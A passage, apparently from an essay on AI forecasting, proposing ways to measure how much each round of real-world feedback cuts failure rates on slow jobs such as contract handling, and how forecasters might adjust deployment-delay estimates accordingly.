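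For slow jobs, we need to know how much each learning round reduces the failure rate. A company handling 100,000 contracts a day could measure this in about six months by comparing two successive rounds. A tenfold reduction would favour the optimists, while a reduction of half or less would favour the sceptics. Corrections that keep failing on slightly different cases, as Waymo's did at closed freeway lanes, would also favour the sceptics.

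A company can also test whether better general learning is replacing slow rounds of real-world feedback by recording each new model's failure rate before giving it any new contract results. If a model trained only on old records and quickly checked work fails a tenth as often as its predecessor, and the next model improves by as much again, that would suggest it is, and forecasters should shorten the delay they add. If several generations do much better on benchmarks but still fail once in 1,000 contracts, forecasters should lengthen the delay.
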